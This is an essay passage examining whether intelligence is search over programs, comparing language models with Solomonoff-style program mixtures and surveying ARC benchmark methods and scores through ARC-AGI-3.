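The most direct test is to compare language models with a mixture that a computer can calculate exactly. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* reports such a test on 26 models with up to 35 billion parameters. The mixture combines 177,591 programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a pattern, for example, and others derive each digit from the previous two. The shortest program takes 3.6 bits to describe and the longest takes 20.4, so the shortest gets about 117,000 times as much weight as the longest.

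The test relies on dominance, which limits how much worse a mixture can compress a sequence than any predictor it includes. The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) rule, a close relative of Laplace's, predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this rule a tenth of its weight never needs more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, extra bits to encode a sequence compared with the rule alone. The team measured how many extra bits each language model needed on its worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model needed 4.5, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

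The limit of 3.32 bits is somewhat arbitrary because it follows from the choice of one tenth. Solomonoff's own mixture may fall behind the KT rule by the length of the rule's shortest program, which could easily be more than 36 bits on an ordinary machine. Whether the gap stops growing is a better test. In longer runs of 256 digits, the gap levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, but it kept growing for three others. It would not grow forever for any mixture containing the KT rule, but 256 digits are too few to show that it has no limit for those three models.

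The way the team read the models' predictions may also have affected the results. It kept only the probabilities for the three digits and rescaled them to add up to one, which for one model discarded up to 83 per cent of the probability. The three models whose gaps levelled off also put the most probability on other tokens.

The program-weighted mixture has higher losses on sequences from longer programs. In the Qwen3.5 family, the pattern of losses came closer to the mixture's as models grew from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, but in the Gemma 4 family, larger models were further from it. Putting a space after each digit removed most of the Qwen trend, and training models to follow instructions or to reason made little difference.

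## The ARC puzzles and the claim that intelligence is search over programs

The language models in the last section poorly approximated a mixture over short programs. The third claim, that intelligence is search over programs, could still be true, because a system could search over programs without averaging them as Solomonoff's predictor does. Branwen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2024 that all intelligence amounts to "search over Turing machines". A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer running one program. On this view, learning means searching through more and longer programs and applying them case by case. Intelligence would then consist of a huge number of special cases that brains and networks have learned, with no master algorithm behind them.

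Branwen's main evidence is the success of scaling. He used to think that AI would need deep mathematical insight, and that it was magical thinking to expect the right algorithm to turn up once computers were fast enough. He treated GPT-3 as the crucial test, since it was mostly a much bigger GPT-2, and its results changed his mind. He adds that one can usually extract a small model that does a particular task as well as the large network it came from, and that nobody has found an "IQ gland", a spot in the brain where an injury removes the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

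All of this fits his view, but it also fits others. A single general method used throughout the cortex wouldn't have one location either. Extracting a small model shows that the solution to a task is small once found, but doesn't show much about how the large network found it. Someone who believed in one general learning rule would also expect more data and computing power to help.

Patel objected that his clever friends seem to have more general horsepower, not a long list of special tricks. Branwen replied that they have more computing power, so they can search over more programs for longer. He later added a note comparing this to graphics chips. A new chip trains smarter networks than an old one because it does more multiplications per second, but the old chip could run the finished network and get the same answers, given enough time.

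Both men accept that people differ in some general ability, but they disagree about whether the difference is a better method or just more computing. If it is just more computing, extra time should make up for lower ability. It often does when someone is following a proof, but that is much less obvious when they are trying to find one.

Patel also asked why intelligence took so long to evolve if it is only search. Branwen answered that search is slow and unreliable and uses a lot of resources. If a small program solves an animal's problem, evolution can encode it in the genes, and the animal has it from birth. Learning is useful only where surroundings change and the animal lives long enough to benefit.

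### Many special programs and no explicit average

Each hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture describes the whole sequence. In Branwen's picture, each program handles one kind of problem, and nothing weights the programs by length. Solomonoff's theory would treat the entire collection, along with whatever picks the right program for each problem, as one long program.

A neural network may still add together the outputs of many small circuits, each only somewhat better than guessing. Kaarel, one of Lucius's colleagues, tentatively describes networks trained on operations like addition on a clock face this way in their discussion of deep learning. If each circuit answers a yes-or-no question correctly 55 per cent of the time and the circuits err independently, a majority vote of 101 circuits is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a vote of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent.

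Kaarel compares this to the way Solomonoff's predictor runs its surviving programs and combines their forecasts. The resemblance is loose, because the predictor drops a program that predicts with certainty as soon as it makes one mistake, while the network keeps circuits that are wrong almost half the time. Kaarel also suspects that training selects circuits that cover each other's weaknesses, which Bayes' rule never does.

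If intelligence is one compact method, making it better at one subject should make it better at the rest, whereas an ensemble of special methods would have to learn each new subject separately. Some facts about the brain favour the ensemble. For example, people with damage to part of the visual cortex can lose the ability to recognise faces but still recognise objects. Branwen's view is between the two, because the search that finds the special solutions is itself general, and a faster search would help with every subject.

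### A rule from a few coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a good test of the claim because the solver has to infer a short rule from very little data. The AI researcher François Chollet published it in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver sees two to six pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and has to apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. One rule might make objects fall as if under gravity, while another might erase everything except the largest shape. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the solver usually gets two guesses.

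If the answer is a 10 by 10 grid, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour it, and each can be produced by some rule that fits all the demonstrations. The identity and the cubic raised the same problem. People still solve most of the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 people recruited online averaged 76 per cent on the training puzzles and 64 per cent on a harder public set.

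Solomonoff's approach to such a puzzle would be to find all the programs that reproduce the demonstrations, run them on the new grid, and add up the weights of the programs that give each answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 20-bit program gives answer A, while two 21-bit programs and a 22-bit program all give answer B. Their weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 2 : 1, so B beats A by five to four, even though the shortest program gives A. A solver that stops at the first program that fits cannot compare these totals.

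### Searching with hand-written instructions

Chollet ran the first ARC contest in 2020 and correctly predicted that program search would win. The entrants wrote small languages of grid operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, and had a computer try combinations until one reproduced every demonstration. GPT-3 scored zero. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) reports that the winner solved 19 per cent of the hidden puzzles and that later versions of the method reached 36 per cent.

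The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, which limits the search. A language with a hundred operations has a million three-step programs and 10²⁰ ten-step ones. The search also depends on the designers' knowledge, which is built into the operations. The gravity puzzle takes one step if the language has an operation that drops every object to the floor, but it needs loops and tests if the language can only move single cells.

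In 2025, a second version, ARC-AGI-2, removed the puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of the remaining puzzles combine two or more rules. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a 2026 program that attempts ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. AlexNot evolves programs that compress the puzzle well, using hand-written pattern detectors to decide what to try. It keeps a distribution of answers instead of a single best one, so it is closer to Solomonoff's predictor than most ARC solvers. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle.

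Another design drops the list of programs but keeps the preference for short descriptions. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) start with a random network of only 76,000 parameters for each puzzle. They train it on that puzzle alone to describe the grids, including the missing answer, in as few bits as possible. This solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, which is a respectable score given so little training data. It is about as pure a test of compression as ARC has had, although Liao and Gu did design the network around the symmetries of coloured grids.

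### Letting a trained network make the guesses

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and tested each one on the demonstrations. The method scored 43 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of programs doubled. Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

These numbers give a rough measure of how much the model's training helped. To have a good chance of finding a correct program in 2,048 tries, the model has to give the correct programs a total probability of at least about one in 2,048, which corresponds to 11 bits. A 300-character program takes 2,400 bits as plain text. Training on human code accounts for much of the difference. The puzzle's demonstrations account for some of it too, because the model read them before guessing, whereas simple brute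 force tries the same programs in the same order for every puzzle.

A network can also output the answer grid directly, without producing a program. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one such network, which has 75 million parameters and was trained only on ARC data. The company's researchers had planned to train a scoring function to guide an evolutionary search. The search worked less well than they had hoped, and the network they had built to supply its candidates was the better solver. Training the network and generating all its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. It solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

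Scores in the contests rose even faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry of 2025, from a team called NVARC, scored 24.03 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. It relied on large amounts of synthetic data and on test-time training, which adjusts the network's parameters on each puzzle's demonstrations before answering. A year later, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that four teams had passed 85 per cent. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 per cent. Chen's system ran offline on open-source AI, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

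General-purpose models had reached that level without a contest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, a news report from July 2026, gives 90.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes 95.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

| Method | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
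| Hand-built program search, 2020 winner | 19 | |
| Hand-built program search, best by 2024 | 36 | |
| AlexNot, hand-built search with pattern detectors | | 13.33 |
| Compressing each puzzle alone | 20 | |
| GPT-4o, 2,048 programs per puzzle | 43 | |
| Small network trained only on ARC data | 76 | 17 |
| NVARC, 2025 contest winner | | 24.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 |
| Chen, 2026 contest winner | | 91.25 |
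| GPT-6.2 Astra | | 95.8 |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles and very different budgets, so only the large gaps mean much.

### Knowing where to look

Learned guesses are far better than enumeration when measured by the number of programs tried. Comparing them by computing power is harder, because each of GPT-4o's guesses took vastly more arithmetic than checking one combination of hand-written operations. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the contests, puts NVARC's cost at $0.20 a puzzle, more than 5,000 times AlexNot's. But giving an exhaustive search 5,000 times as much computing would not close a gap like this, because the search would reach programs only about 12 bits longer, which is less than two more steps in a language with a hundred operations.

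The two approaches also solve different puzzles. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's network and got 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, higher than either scored alone. If the network's learned knowledge were just a faster way to do the same search, adding a weaker searcher should not have helped so much.

Branwen can answer that the learned knowledge came from an earlier search during training. By his account, once DeepMind had enough computing power to train many versions of AlphaZero, its game-playing program, it found that it could get better models while removing more and more of the program's search through future moves. The search had moved from playing to training. But calling both training and Levin's method "search" hides the fact that gradient descent keeps improving one network, while Levin's method learns nothing from its failures.

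Chollet describes trained networks much as Branwen does but draws the opposite conclusion. He sees a language model as a database of small programs, from which a prompt retrieves one or combines a few. Limited memory forces the model to build new programs from pieces of old ones, which gives it some ability to generalise. But to him, having these programs is only skill, while intelligence is efficiency at producing new ones. He compares mistaking one for the other to confusing a road network with a company that builds roads. He doesn't count brute-force search as intelligence either, because a person looking at an ARC puzzle sees two or three possible rules and checks them rather than running through millions.

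In 2024, Chollet and Knoop used this account to argue that language models could not beat ARC, even if scaled up. The scores above contradict that prediction. Part of the account still holds, because the models that succeeded do more than retrieve. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the contest entries adapt to each puzzle. Chollet and Knoop had called for combining learned intuition with program search, and one could see today's systems as a version of this in which the search happens in written reasoning.

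### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the number of actions an AI takes on a level with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players, then squares the ratio. If the person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1 per cent for that level. Trial and error in the game therefore lowers the score sharply, though the AI may think for as long as it likes between moves.

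At launch, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in one of two test set-ups. The standard set-up keeps only the notes the model writes between moves. The other, a "provider adapter", also keeps the model's internal reasoning.

| Model | Standard set-up (%) | With adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
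| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

GPT-6 Astra's play is some of the best evidence for Branwen's view. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it turned each unfamiliar game into a few compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. That looks much like finding a short program that explains the data. The model also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

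The costs are harder to reconcile with Branwen's view. At the same maximum effort setting, the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent while the cost fell from about $26,000 to $17,000. The weights were the same and the model apparently did less computing, so the improvement came from a better memory. Memory no doubt saves the model from repeating searches it has already done, as a defender of the search view would say, but Branwen told Patel that differences in intelligence come only from computing power for search.

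Other results support the idea that models rely on a stock of special cases. Researchers gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a hand-crafted strategy that scored 97.1 per cent on a game the researchers knew and 0 per cent on one they didn't. Claude Opus 5 was much better at ARC-AGI-3 than its predecessors, but it came out after the format was public. It improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning built. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on that genre of puzzle.

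### Could anything fail to be a search?

Branwen starts from the premise that Turing machines can describe anything that happens. If so, saying that intelligence consists of Turing machines excludes nothing, and only the word "search" can make the claim informative. But Branwen uses "search" for gradient descent, evolution and a person thinking. Used that broadly, the word also covers Levin's method, which is hopeless in practice.

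Two people have used this idea to make opposite predictions about the inside of a network, so it is too loose to tell us much about what is there. Tan (2024) was giving up on tracing how networks work internally when he wrote *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. In a comment under the essay, he suggested that Branwen's definition was the closest to what machine learning has found, and asked why anyone should expect to understand such a system from its parts. Furman's essay on program synthesis treats the idea that networks find programs as a reason to expect understandable parts, and gives examples.

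Tan also thought that expert knowledge and built-in bias had largely lost out to computing power and data. Another commenter on the essay replied that no amount of computing power would make it feasible to try every algorithm. Image generators exploit the fact that neighbouring parts of a picture are related, and transformers exploit relations between pairs of words. Without some such bias, the search would fail. ARC supports this, since even the solvers with no pretraining had a designer who knew about grids. A slight bias seems to help a lot, but the search view has to assume it.

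Branwen's denial of a master algorithm is the more informative half of his claim because it could be proved wrong. A researcher would refute it by finding one routine inside a large model that accounts for most of the model's performance on every kind of new problem.

### Inventing the wheel

Kaarel has a different complaint. Evolution, which proceeds by small local changes, has hardly ever produced a wheel, though the idea is simple and people thought of it. Kaarel suspects that gradient descent could not invent most mathematical concepts either. A mathematician looking for a good definition works out what it needs to do and then what would do it, rather than shuffling symbols until a theorem comes out. Kaarel's other example is the parity problem, which is easy with algebra but very hard for gradient descent.

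Kaarel would call tools, language, logic and "investigating how to think" more central to intelligence than anything like gradient descent. On this view, asking for the formula for thinking is like asking for the formula for mathematics, because people keep inventing new ways to think, and each one changes what they can discover next.

Lucius replied that both could be true. Someone who wants to build a car may make only small mental moves from one second to the next, but their progress so far determines what they try next. They might first design one in an imaginary world where wheels turn without engines, then apply the result to the real problem. The rules for choosing such detours could start out crude, such as repeating what worked last time, and improve by the same kind of learning as everything else. Over years, the path would look nothing like a local search.

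This is a good answer to the objection that local search can't invent anything. It gives less support to the claim that intelligence is *just* search, because most of the achievement now lies in choosing the problem and how to express it. In an ARC solver whose language has no notion of an object, the gravity rule is long and hard to find. Once something adds that notion, the rule is short and trivial to find. Adding it could be called a search over languages, but then someone has to explain how that search works, since there are even more languages to choose from than programs.

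Recent results leave this open. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand is a modest example of a system inventing its own terms. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees this year's AI-assisted proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, as signs that AI can work exhaustively through an open problem once somebody has formalised it. The team plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that need new ideas as well as known ones, to test what it calls the invention gap.

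### Observations that would count against the claim

To test the claim, its defenders would have to define in advance what counts as search. Greenblatt's experiment measured search by the number of programs tried per puzzle, and accuracy rose with that number, as the claim predicts. The small network at Cognizant is a problem for the claim under this narrow definition, because it did better than GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1 without writing any programs. Counting training as search removes the problem, but defenders would then have to measure how much searching the training did, and there is no agreed way to do that.

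Branwen's own arguments suggest cleaner tests. He says that no part of the brain is responsible for fluid intelligence. Researchers could test the equivalent claim about a neural network by disabling its components one at a time and checking for one whose loss ruins performance on unfamiliar puzzles but not on practised tasks. He also says that a large network is an ensemble of small models. If so, it should be possible to extract a small model for almost any single ARC-AGI-3 game that plays it as well as the large one does. Repeated failure to do this would suggest that the large network has something that can't be broken down into special cases. It would suggest the same if training a model on one subject improved its performance on an unrelated one, provided the two had no routines in common.

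ARC-AGI-4 may offer a test of the "nothing else" in Branwen's reply to Patel, the claim that more intelligence only ever means more search. That claim would be hard to maintain if scores stayed flat however much computing the systems used, and then rose with the same amount of computing because of a change in how the systems form new concepts.
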